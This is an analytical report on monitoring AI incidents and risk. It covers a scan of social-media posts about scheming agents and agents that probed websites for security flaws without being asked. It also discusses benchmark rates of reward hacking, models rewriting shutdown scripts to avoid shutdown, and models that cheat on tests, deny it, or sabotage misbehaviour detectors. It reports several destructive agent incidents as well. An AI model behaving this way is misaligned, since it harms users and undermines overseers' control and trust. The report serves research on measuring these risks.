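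Researchers collected 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. Each post mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a chat link. A cheap language model kept any post that might be relevant, which left 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored these from 0 to 9, with instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt and to prefer ordinary error as an explanation. Of these, 895 posts scored 5 or more. Merging duplicates and removing experiments left 698 incidents.

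Most of these incidents were minor, but some did real damage. In one, a coding agent destroyed a system that held two and a half years of student submissions. In another, an agent that was supposed to clear a cache deleted the contents of a user's entire drive. In the highest-scoring incident, rated 8, an agent responded to a volunteer maintainer's rejection of its code by publishing a blog post that shamed him. The researchers found nothing catastrophic.

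The total depends heavily on the inclusion threshold. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, which allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or some doubt about credibility. A threshold of 6 would have left 182.

A model did most of the sorting, though people read many of the most striking cases. To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts by hand. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the experts agreed with each other at 0.70, and Claude agreed with their consensus at 0.77. This is good evidence that the model could apply the rubric, but not that it was more reliable than the experts, because an average of two people's scores is a steadier target than either person's. The test also can't be used to estimate what share of the 698 incidents were genuine, because the researchers chose the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour.

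The researchers regard chat links as impossible to fake, but users can doctor screenshots or leave out the earlier message that explains what the AI did. The merging rules could also combine two real events into one, for example if two people lost data to the same product within 60 days and described it in similar words. X overrepresents people who use AI at work or worry about AI safety, which is partly why the researchers chose it.

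The researchers found that incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Posts that passed the first filter rose by a factor of only 1.7, and negative posts about AI in general by 1.3, so an increase in complaints about AI cannot explain most of the rise. But the researchers acknowledge that people may have started using agents much more or become better at capturing evidence. Without a measure of how much people used agents, the result does not show that a typical agent became more likely to scheme.

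### Traces that agents leave themselves

Screenshots still depend on a user who notices something odd and posts about it, but agents that use public websites can leave records without any user being involved. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) uses records from urlquery.net, a free security service that visits a web address on a user's behalf and publishes the result by default. AI agents had been using the service to reach pages they could not open directly. The researchers gathered tens of thousands of these requests, and Transluce, the nonprofit laboratory where several of them work, released the dataset on 23 September 2026.

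The earliest clear case is from 6 March, when an agent was trying to retrieve Thai drug-enforcement statistics and moved to a more elaborate method each time one failed. Thousands of requests from mid-April onwards used the same technique. In May and June, after ordinary retrieval had failed, agents probed three public data providers for security flaws. Nobody had asked them to hack anything, and none of the attempts appears to have worked. Before this dataset, the earliest known activity dated from May, so the dataset moved the start back by about two months. Cruder requests for some of the same data provide weaker evidence of activity going back to November 2025.

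The evidence linking the attempts to a developer is circumstantial but fairly strong. The researchers tied two of the three attempts to a group of agents that had been using a German wiki as a message board, and OpenAI has confirmed that those agents were its own. The two sets of activity shared targets, tactics and timing, and the urlquery traffic collapsed on the same day as activity on the wiki. The researchers are less sure that the November 2025 agents were the same ones.

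The dataset is also incomplete, and the missing requests could include the worst cases. Users with an account can make their requests private, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026) reports that agents tried to register an account on 14 June. Cable and colleagues say they cannot rule out successful attacks through private requests or other services.

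A week later, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, used the same method on the same data, combined with records from a Portuguese web archive, and found two more failed hacking attempts. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* page has since added volunteers' findings. One involves models from three other developers, and in two others both the model and its operator are unknown. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), a group of volunteers searching on their own also could not usually tell who was running the agents they found. The group traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a school chemistry class, but much of what it found lacked independent confirmation.

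Public traces are valuable mainly because developers do not control them. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) points out that developers' own records have gaps too. OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the runs behind two of its reported cases, and Anthropic's first scan missed one of its four incidents. Neither kind of record is ground truth, but comparing them is useful because they miss different things.

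The Transluce dataset, however, came too late to serve as an early warning. The request of 6 March had been public for 201 days when the researchers published it. Someone who had spotted it at the time would have had about four months' notice before the attack on Hugging Face. To give that kind of notice, researchers have to search continuously and know roughly what to look for, and in March nobody outside the developers knew that.

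### Which faults better collection can repair

The revision of old records is the easiest fault to repair. When AIID's editors merge two entries for the same company, that company's incident count can change although nothing new has happened. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to change the boundary of an incident silently, but many explanatory notes are optional. The OECD has been relabelling everything it collected before November 2024 with its newer method. The older method, described in the OECD's *Event Registry data*, included a score for the tone of an article's first five sentences. A researcher who downloaded the data in 2024 and again in 2026 could therefore find two different versions of the 2022 data. Dated copies and a public log of changes would solve this. AIID already provides exports that researchers can date and keep.

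Inconsistent labels are harder to fix. Sidhu and colleagues report that AIID offers several classification schemes but that nobody has applied any of them to the full database. Using more than one coder at least shows which incidents are hard to label. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used three language models to sort 6,639 incidents into 20 categories and flagged the cases where they disagreed. Its labels were less reliable for social harms such as discrimination and deepfakes, where the text came from AIAAIC and read like journalism. Clearer instructions and published disagreements would help with some of this. But if an article doesn't say what the system did, better coding will make the labels more consistent without making them more accurate.

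Gaps in coverage between countries and languages can be partly repaired. *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* (Iradukunda, 2026) found that African countries accounted for about 1.3% of incidents in the OECD monitor and 4.2% of those in AIID between February 2020 and July 2026. The continent has more than 1.5 billion people, nearly a fifth of the world's population. Some of the gap must reflect lower use of AI, but nobody knows how much. The mix of cases suggests that many incidents are missing, since most of those recorded are deepfakes, scams and other easily seen harms, while failures inside institutions hardly appear.

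AIID's higher share may owe something to its editors, who scan African news sources and fact-checking services. It still amounts to fewer African cases, very roughly 60 against 120 in the OECD monitor, if the two percentages are applied to the totals from the spring of 2026. Iradukunda recommends support for local researchers, journalists and civil society groups, who are best placed to notice harm. That seems right, because translation software can help databases use a Tigrinya newspaper's stories, but local journalists still have to report them.

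Verifying the claims in incident databases takes investigators, and collecting more articles is no substitute. AIID uses words such as "reportedly" in its titles to show that it is recording allegations, and the OECD states that it does not independently verify the contents of the news articles. Both could label each entry as an allegation, an admission or an official finding, which would let analysts set aside the weakest evidence. Turning an allegation into an official finding requires someone who can question the people involved and examine the system.

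Public accounts of most incidents also leave out the technical cause. Marko Grobelnik, an AI expert and Slovenia's digital champion at the European Commission, told a summit in February that with current monitoring "we don't have any notion of causality" (Business Standard, 2026). *The Agent Incident Registry* requires fields for how an agent failed, which older databases omit or leave optional. This will help when a developer has published a detailed account. For most incidents, the field will stay empty until the developer or operator shares its logs, either voluntarily or because a law requires it.

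Selection by newsworthiness is the most fundamental bias because it affects which events the databases contain at all. It can also distort trends. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites research showing that news coverage per fatal air accident rose between 1996 and 2017 even as such accidents became rarer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that public interest in AI raises AIID's numbers, while familiarity lowers them as individual failures stop being news, and suggests that the second effect is probably much larger. If so, harm could be rising steeply even while the number of recorded incidents stays flat.

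*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that databases built on media coverage overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Relying on companies' own publications similarly overrepresents those that disclose more. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases that an AI agent found in public documents, and 21 of them came from Anthropic's reports on its own models. This doesn't mean that Anthropic's models cause seven-eighths of all incidents, and ranking companies on such data would penalise the one that published most.

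Adding court records, consumer complaints and the kinds of traces that Transluce used can reduce this bias, but it does little to capture harm that never takes the form of an event. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children from AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor. Acute and shocking cases were more likely to appear in these databases than slow ones, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, and none of the incidents included a child's own account. When an event has left a trace in at least one source, statistical methods can sometimes estimate how many similar events every source missed. They cannot estimate harm that the child, the parents and the school all fail to connect to a chatbot, because no source records it.

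## Test results as earlier signals

Incident databases and public traces provide signals only after something has gone wrong, whereas tests can provide them before the public has used the model. Capability tests measure what a model can do when asked, such as breaking into a simulated network. Propensity tests measure what it tends to do unasked, such as cheating on a task. A warning system needs both because a dangerous capability often causes harm only when someone with bad intentions uses it, while a bad tendency can cause harm during ordinary work.

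Test results can provide a signal well before an event. In June 2025, thirteen months before the Hugging Face breach became public, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described models from several developers that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or tampering with the task. Reward hacking means scoring well in a way the task's designer did not intend. When METR asked the models about this behavior, they disavowed cheating. A reader of the post could have guessed that models would keep cheating on tests, but probably not that they would attack another company to find the answers.

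### Concordia AI's risk index

Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. Its first quarterly edition, for the third quarter of 2025, covered cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control in models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. A capability score is based on tests of dangerous knowledge and skill. A safety score is based on tests such as whether the model refuses harmful requests and withstands jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat its safeguards. The platform combines the two scores into a risk index, which ranks more capable and less safe models as riskier.

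A combined index can hide which of its parts changed. Suppose an index multiplied capability by 1 minus safety, with both scored from 0 to 1. A weak model with poor safeguards (capability 0.4, safety 0.2) would get 0.32, and so would a strong model with decent ones (0.8 and 0.6). If someone then removed the safeguards from both, the weak model's index would rise to 0.4 and the strong model's to 0.8. Anyone using the index for warning therefore needs to see both scores.

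Concordia's main finding was that the highest index on record had risen within a year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. This record can never fall, and one careless release can raise it even if every other developer improves. Several developers did improve. The indices for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models spiked early and then declined in three of the four domains, while those for the GPT and Claude families stayed low throughout. The record is the right number to watch if a single bad model is enough to cause a catastrophe, but it is a poor guide to the model that a typical person uses.

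Concordia AI's newer results, in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), concern a single model. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment, published in November, but had no say over the tests or findings. The model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and the best open-weight models in all five areas tested, including harmful manipulation. Its safeguards were weaker against jailbreaks that adapted to its responses, which cut its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Adding external guardrails improved its robustness by 18 to 47 points. The model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being shut down in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. Since people who download an open-weight model decide whether to add guardrails, Concordia AI concludes that lower dangerous capability does not necessarily mean lower risk in deployment.

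### The UK's trend lines

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of tests of more than 30 systems. It plots the best result so far in each domain and avoids comparing developers. Each model normally makes ten attempts at each task.

The UK AI Security Institute's most useful measure for early warning is the length of cyber task that a model can complete. The institute's experts estimate how long each task would take a human specialist, and analysts then find the length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months or faster. In a 2026 update, the institute wrote that the length was doubling every few months and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. The difference is large for anyone planning a year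 ahead, because a model that manages one-hour tasks today would manage tasks of nearly three hours in a year if the length doubled every eight months, and eight hours if it doubled every four months.

The report also shows why capability and propensity need separate tests. Success on the institute's self-replication tests, which check whether a model could copy itself onto other computers, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but there was no evidence at that time of models attempting it spontaneously. The institute warns against reading the report as a forecast. It also keeps the details of its most dangerous tasks secret to prevent misuse, so outsiders cannot repeat them.

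### Gray Swan's cheating rates

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the Pittsburgh AI security firm Gray Swan, gives separate results for each model. It launched on 1 December 2026 with 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports. The benchmarks include tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, and of resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

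The benchmark closest to the events of summer 2026 measures reward hacking. Gray Swan puts agents through 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks, records the share of runs in each scenario where the agent cheats, and averages the 25 shares. The tracker lists 20 models, and the table shows a selection. Some of the figures come from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

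| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

An average over scenarios can hide very different behaviour. A model would score 8% if it cheated every time in two of 25 scenarios and never in the rest, or if it cheated 8% of the time in all of them. A customer might be able to work around cheating that is limited to two scenarios, but cheating that is spread across all of them could occur anywhere.

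Even the lowest cheating rates can add up to many dishonest actions. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's advice to aim for a rate very close to zero, because agents have chances to cheat many times a day. If an agent had 50 chances a day, a rate of 0.8% would mean one dishonest action every two and a half days. A company running a thousand agents would have 400 a day.

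The level also depends heavily on who wrote the test. CheatBench, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released in autumn 2026, gave Claude Opus 5.5 a cheating probability of 11%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. That was the best result, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%, while Grok was at 78%. Both tests put Grok near the bottom and Opus 5.5 near the top, which is some evidence that they measure a common tendency. But a regulator who set a limit of 10% would fail Opus 5.5 on CheatBench and pass it on the other test. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* found that results in its four scenarios were highly sensitive to prompt wording. One of CheatBench's authors told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes curb cheating.

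The trend is also unclear. Gray Swan found its lowest rates in recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) concluded in September that models increasingly cheat on tests and that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways. Both could be true if developers have trained out the obvious tricks but not the ones a benchmark is least likely to catch.

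In its launch statement, Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for its public evaluations itself and keeps full editorial control. It also sells testing to the laboratories it rates, and it built 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia, which makes its own models. There is no obvious sign of favouritism so far, since Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst on prompt injection, where attackers succeeded 94.3% of the time within 15 attempts. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, but developers can still tune models to a known kind of test.

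### Telling defenders before the public

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system for the United States that, unlike a dashboard, gives specific people the job of responding. A dual-use capability, such as finding software flaws automatically, could seriously threaten security or public safety but may also help defenders. The proposal borrows from cybersecurity, where a researcher who discovers a flaw normally tells the software's maker privately and publishes only after there has been time to fix it.

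1. A finder discovers the capability. This may be the developer, an independent researcher or a government evaluator.
2. The finder reports it to a coordinator, a single government office that Congress would designate. Some reports would be mandatory and others voluntary.
3. The coordinator triages the reports and passes on the noteworthy ones. Developers and agencies would agree on a common vocabulary for this beforehand, ideally modelled on a scheme that cybersecurity teams use to decide which software flaws need attention first.
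4. Defenders receive the report in private. These are working groups of government agencies, each with a lead agency, along with AI companies and other firms that can help.
5. The defenders prepare. Agencies assess the impact and secure vulnerable systems, developers reduce the immediate risk, and the companies that supply computing power can add security, keep records and help with enforcement.

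In one of the paper's two worked scenarios, a developer finds a strong hacking capability in a model before release. The government and the developer then use that capability to help defend critical infrastructure. In the other, an open-source biological design tool becomes meaningfully better at designing pathogens. There is no release to delay, so governments track progress and develop countermeasures gradually.

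The analogy only partly fits the second scenario. A software maker can usually patch a flaw, but nobody can remove a capability from every model that will ever have it. Defenders have to change hospitals, power grids and laboratories instead, which takes longer and involves far more people. Each of those people has to know something about the threat, so it is also harder to keep secret.

The triage step depends on a clear definition of dangerous capabilities, but many of the experts whom O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought existing definitions too vague. The researchers expected this vagueness to lead companies afraid of liability to over-report, and companies unsure whether the law would protect them to under-report. They also assumed that good tests exist and will improve. That assumption matters a great deal, because a coordinator can only pass on what a test has found.

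### Reporting before the red line

Waiting to report a capability until it is fully dangerous leaves defenders less time. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) suggests that developers report its components, the skills without which the harmful action would be impossible, as soon as they identify them, before the model's release. Apollo arranges these precursory capabilities in zones that lead towards a red line, the point at which the risk becomes unacceptable. National AI safety institutes would receive the reports, guard them more closely as the zones approached the line, and alert each other when a model entered a new zone. The American scheme has no such international channel.

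The UK institute's tests of the design of plasmids, circular pieces of DNA useful in genetic engineering, show what a precursor might look like. Given a general description, models could already find the right sequences in online databases, but they often failed to join them in the correct order. Retrieval would be a precursor, and progress on assembly would be a reason to tell other governments.

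Testing for precursor skills is the closest thing in AI to measuring slip on a fault, but nobody has established the sequence of steps with similar confidence. External software can also supply a skill that the model lacks. In late 2024, the best software built around a model raised average success on a set of programming tasks by almost 40%, according to the UK AI Security Institute, so a model two zones from the red line in the laboratory could be closer to it when a customer uses it. Many precursors are also ordinary skills, such as searching databases, and people would soon stop reading alerts if the system sent one each time a model improved at them.

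### How much time a warning buys

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means that with the right tools and access the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections in response. If another developer's open-weight model reaches the same level, those protections will not apply to it, and no company will be able to withdraw it.

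The UK trends report put the gap between closed and open models at four to eight months, citing external data. If it takes six months in this case, the open model arrives in early March 2027. Defenders do not get all of that time. If testing starts at release, then

time to prepare = gap − testing − notification.

Suppose evaluators need six weeks to establish what the model can do, and the coordinator needs two more to check the report and notify the defenders. Both figures are assumptions, because no such coordinator has a track record. The defenders would hear in early November and have four months.

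| Gap between closed and open models | Time left if testing starts at release | Time left if defenders know by release |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 month | 3 months |
| 4 months | 2 months | 4 months |
| 6 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| 8 months | 6 months | 8 months |

The three-month row covers the case where the gap keeps narrowing, as it did over the two years before the UK report. A two-month delay uses up a quarter of an eight-month gap but two-thirds of a three-month one. Private reporting before release therefore becomes more valuable as open models catch up, and a notification process that once seemed quick enough may become too slow.

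Four months is enough time to patch a program that its maker still supports, but not to replace old hospital equipment whose manufacturer has gone out of business. The four-month gap is a general estimate, and a particular dangerous skill could spread faster or slower.

More seriously, the calculation assumes that attackers cannot misuse the closed model in the meantime, but the UK institute found vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system it tested. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard (2026)* reports that the costs differed more than a hundredfold between models. Two of the models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, withstood every attack FAR.AI ran, and it found no universal jailbreak for them below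 an estimated $14,000. If a model is cheap to jailbreak, defenders have almost no lead time, regardless of what open-weight developers do.

### From a score to a danger

All of this assumes that higher scores mean more danger. The second International AI Safety Report, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, warns of an "evaluation gap" and says that benchmark results alone "cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk".

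In biology, test scores can rise without an increase in harm. In a study by the UK institute, non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group that had only the internet. If one in ten of the internet group had succeeded, that would correspond to about one in three of the AI group. The study is much better evidence than a multiple-choice test, because it measures what the model adds to a person's own ability. But someone with a protocol still has to obtain the materials, carry out the work and avoid being caught, and AI may help little with some of those steps.

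Successful warnings make it harder to check whether test results predict harm. The International AI Safety Report (2026) describes how several companies released models with stronger safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. If no attack follows, that alone will not show whether the safeguards worked or the tests exaggerated the danger.

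Developers sometimes avoid the question by comparing models. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes checking whether a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than an earlier one, and drawing conclusions about relative risk. This is reasonable if the earlier model has been in wide use for years without trouble, but much weaker if it came out four months ago, since harm may take longer than that to appear.

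Harm can also come from abilities that no frontier test would flag. Fake nude images of classmates are increasingly common, and making them does not require a model with expert scientific skill. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* describes a criminal with little technical skill who used Claude in 2025 to build ransomware and sell it as a service. Such harm can grow with the number of users even when capability scores do not change, so data on use and incidents are a better guide to these dangers than a dashboard of capability scores.

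Test scores can mislead in either direction. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations, so a model may appear to have solved a hard problem when it has only exploited the test. A model that recognises a test can cause the opposite error. Concordia AI saw frequent signs of such awareness in the shutdown tests on DeepSeek's model and urged caution in interpreting them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also acknowledges that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. A high cheating rate is therefore a good reason to investigate a model, but models with low rates still need monitoring.

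### Has any test predicted harm?

The best evidence so far is about how minor cheating could lead to worse behaviour. Gray Swan argues that cheating on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems where the stakes are higher, and two experiments give this some support. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* trained a model to cheat on tasks where cheating did minor harm, and found a large increase in successful cheating on tasks where the harm was serious. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports an Anthropic experiment in which a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to deceive, and sabotaged work on a tool for detecting misbehaviour.

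The Anthropic experiment also weakens the argument. When researchers told the model during training that cheating was allowed, its wider misbehaviour fell dramatically. Two models with the same cheating rate could therefore differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

Outside the laboratory, the only evidence that test results give early warning is that some incidents came after them. Cyber scores rose from 2023, and the state-linked attack that used Claude followed in late 2025. METR reported cheating on tests a year before the Hugging Face breach. The test results came first in both cases, but nearly everything about AI was rising over those years, and someone could have "predicted" the same attacks from the number of people using chatbots. People also chose both examples afterwards, when they already knew that the examples fit.

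A proper validation would record the predictions before the outcomes are known. For example, researchers could take Gray Swan's cheating rates for 20 models as of December 2026, then count each model's unauthorised actions per million agent sessions over the following six months. With 20 independent models, a rank correlation would have to exceed about 0.45 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and the threshold would be higher in practice because models from the same developer resemble each other. The cheating rates would also have to predict unauthorised actions better than a model's release date or general ability does. Researchers could run a rougher version now by giving the same test to the models that attacked Hugging Face and to rival models of the same age that did nothing comparable.

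Nobody appears to have published either comparison. The scores needed for the forward-looking one already exist, but developers and the businesses that run their agents hold the count of sessions.

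## From incident counts to a measure of risk

The number of recorded incidents depends on how much people use AI, how often it causes harm, and how many of the harms anyone reports. In symbols,

recorded incidents = exposure × true rate × reporting probability

where the true rate is the number of incidents per unit of use. The people running a warning system mostly want to know the true rate, because a rise in it means that AI has become more dangerous to use.

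### Three unknowns in one number

Suppose a coding agent handled 10 million tasks last year and caused 1,000 incidents, or 100 per million tasks. Suppose also that a database recorded 5% of those incidents, or 50. This year it recorded 100, but use has grown by half, to 15 million tasks, and the share recorded has risen to 8% because journalists have become more interested. The actual number of incidents this year is therefore 100 / 0.08, or 1,250, which is about 83 per million tasks. Recorded incidents have doubled and actual incidents have risen by a quarter, but the true rate per task has fallen by about a sixth.

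Someone who had only the database could not work this out, because many other combinations also produce a doubling:

| Use multiplied by | Reporting probability multiplied by | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.6 | Down by a sixth |
| 1 | 1 | Doubled |
| 2 | 1 | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 1 | Up by a third |
| 4 | 1 | Halved |

More years of counts would not help, since each year adds one known number and three unknown ones.

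The same arithmetic applies to the 4.9-fold rise in scheming incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found on X. If the 1.7-fold rise in posts that passed their first filter measures how much reporting increased, a 2.9-fold rise in agent use would explain the rest, even if the agents behaved as before.

Rankings of companies have the same problem. *Whose Risks Count?* links OpenAI to more incidents than any company that files with the US securities regulator, except Alphabet. Both have very many users, so they could top the list even if every developer's products were equally safe. *The Agent Incident Registry* warns that its counts do not estimate how common incidents are or how risky a vendor is. A company could also appear to have more misuse just because it hired more investigators. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that the number of accounts Anthropic bans reflects its investment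 in detection.

### Filling in the recent months

Epidemiologists have long worked with late and incomplete case counts. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies epidemiological methods to AI incidents, correcting first for reporting delay, then for exposure, then for media attention.

Delay makes the latest months look safer than they were, because some of their incidents have yet to reach the database. Nowcasting estimates the full total from the part that has arrived. The analyst uses older incidents to work out what share normally arrives within one month, two months and so on, then divides each recent count by its share. Here is an invented example, as it might look at the end of November:

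| Month | Recorded so far | Share that has normally arrived by now | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 38 | 95% | 40 |
| October | 36 | 80% | 45 |
| November | 25 | 50% | 50 |

The recorded counts fall by a third, while the estimates rise by a quarter. But the method assumes that reporting delays have not changed. If a new legal deadline had sped up reporting, so that 70% of November's incidents had already been reported, the right estimate would be 36, and incidents would have fallen since October.

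Abraham and colleagues found that delays in AIID averaged 170 days for self-driving cars, but had a median of one day for deepfakes since 2021. Even for deepfakes, their correction multiplied the latest month's count by up to five, so a single extra news story could add five incidents to the estimate. At a US government workshop in May 2026, a co-author of the study who heads the organisation behind the database concluded that nowcasting was possible "but also super hard" (McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*).

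Nowcasting also covers only the incidents that will eventually reach the database. It does nothing about those that nobody ever reports.

### Dividing by exposure

The natural unit of exposure for self-driving cars is the mile. Companies testing them in California must report how far they drive, which totaled 23.4 million miles between December 2020 and November 2024. AIID recorded 39 incidents in that period, or 1.67 per million miles. Abraham and colleagues found that the raw count was flat while the rate fell slightly, and they suggest that growth in driving, rather than growing danger, explains the number of incidents. They may well be right, but the fall in the rate was small enough that it could be due to chance (p = 0.274). The rate is also imperfect because it counts only miles driven in California but includes some incidents from elsewhere.

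Comparisons can be unfair even with a denominator. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, point out that companies choose different vehicles, routes and conditions, so a lower rate may reflect easier driving. Severe crashes are also so rare that showing a difference in safety takes hundreds of millions of miles. And the organisation with the best exposure data usually has an interest in the result. For example, one study compared human drivers' crash rate with that of Waymo's cars over 7.14 million driverless miles, which was possible because Waymo had the mileage data. Lin and colleagues don't consider such studies invalid, but they want the methods to be open and outsiders to repeat the work where possible.

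Conversations are much harder to count than miles. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* estimates how often US users sought support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm, and how often the chatbot responded harmfully, by encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it. Between 2024 and 2025, the estimated number of these conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million, and the number with a harmful response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. Harmful conversations increased by two-thirds, but their share of the total fell from 60% to 33%.

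The researchers estimated the number of harmful conversations rather than measuring it. They multiplied the number of relevant conversations by OpenAI's own figures for undesired replies, which they put at about 60% until July 2025, then 20%, then 8%. Dividing the result by the number of relevant conversations therefore just gives an average of OpenAI's percentages. OpenAI had measured those on "challenging" conversations, so the true share may have been lower throughout. The researchers also had to assume that other chatbots behaved like ChatGPT, because Google had published nothing comparable about Gemini. Their model gave a 59% probability that the rate was falling while use grew, and a 10% probability that both were rising. In the remaining 32% of simulations, it could not classify the trend.

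Still, the estimate is more informative than the incident database. AIID had 2 matching incidents for 2024 and 12 for 2025. When the researchers used a language model to estimate how many harmful conversations those records represented, the total went from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all the increase came from two records that summarised many cases, one of them about an OpenAI statement on users who showed signs of suicidal thoughts.

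Deliberate attacks are harder still, because attackers don't announce how often they try. The framework leaves both cyberattacks and deepfake scams unclassified.

### Adjusting for media attention

When a subject is in the news, journalists look for more cases and readers submit more. Abraham and colleagues used Google searches for "deepfake" to measure this attention. They fitted a model that predicted each month's incidents from searches, the availability of deepfake tools and a smooth trend over time, and treated any excess over the prediction as a sign of higher risk. The model predicted 88% more recorded incidents when searches were 24 points higher on Google's 100-point scale, although this effect could have been due to chance (p = 0.121).

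Harm itself also attracts attention, which is a bigger problem. If fake videos of a singer spread widely, they will lead people to search for "deepfake", and the adjustment will then remove some of the harm from the estimate along with the publicity. Separating the two requires a source that doesn't depend on the news, such as banks' records of fraud losses. The smooth trend creates a similar problem, since a steady acceleration in harm would become part of the prediction and no longer count as excess.

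### The six phases

Abraham and colleagues sort each type of incident into one of six phases instead of trying to calculate an exact rate from the corrected data. Health agencies did much the same during the COVID-19 pandemic, when they had to act on poor data.

| Phase | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | No known incidents, perhaps because nobody has detected any |
| Rare occurrence | Occasional incidents at a very low rate |
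| Rapid expansion and unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use, and no effective controls exist |
| Endemic and unmitigated | The rate settles at a high level |
| Endemic and mitigated | Incidents continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe |
| Rare and mitigated | Few incidents, mostly minor, with working controls |

A type of incident can also move back to an earlier phase, for example if a safeguard stops working. The phases appeal to officials because they help them choose a response. The first two phases may need only passive monitoring, while rapid expansion justifies an immediate investigation.

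The definitions are sensible, but the software that assigns the phases uses only the recent trend and the level of incidents relative to that series' own average. It has no data on most of what the definitions describe, such as whether anyone has introduced a control. In the self-driving data, 26 of 128 months switch between "endemic mitigated" and "endemic unmitigated" depending on whether the cut-off is below half a standard deviation. No month counted as "rare", although 57% of months had no incidents. The average was only 0.6 incidents a month, so a single incident put a month above average.

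### Self-driving cars: checking against an official record

California provides something close to ground truth, because companies testing self-driving cars there must report collisions within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with AIID's incidents from January 2019 to February 2025. (They count 85 months, although those dates span only 74.)

The two records had little in common. AIID never listed more than four incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between them was 0.123, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Shifting one series by two months, to allow for slow reporting, raised the correlation only to 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

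The researchers then applied the phase rules to each series separately. The phases agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses this as a share of the possible improvement over chance:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so the database was almost useless for identifying the official phase.

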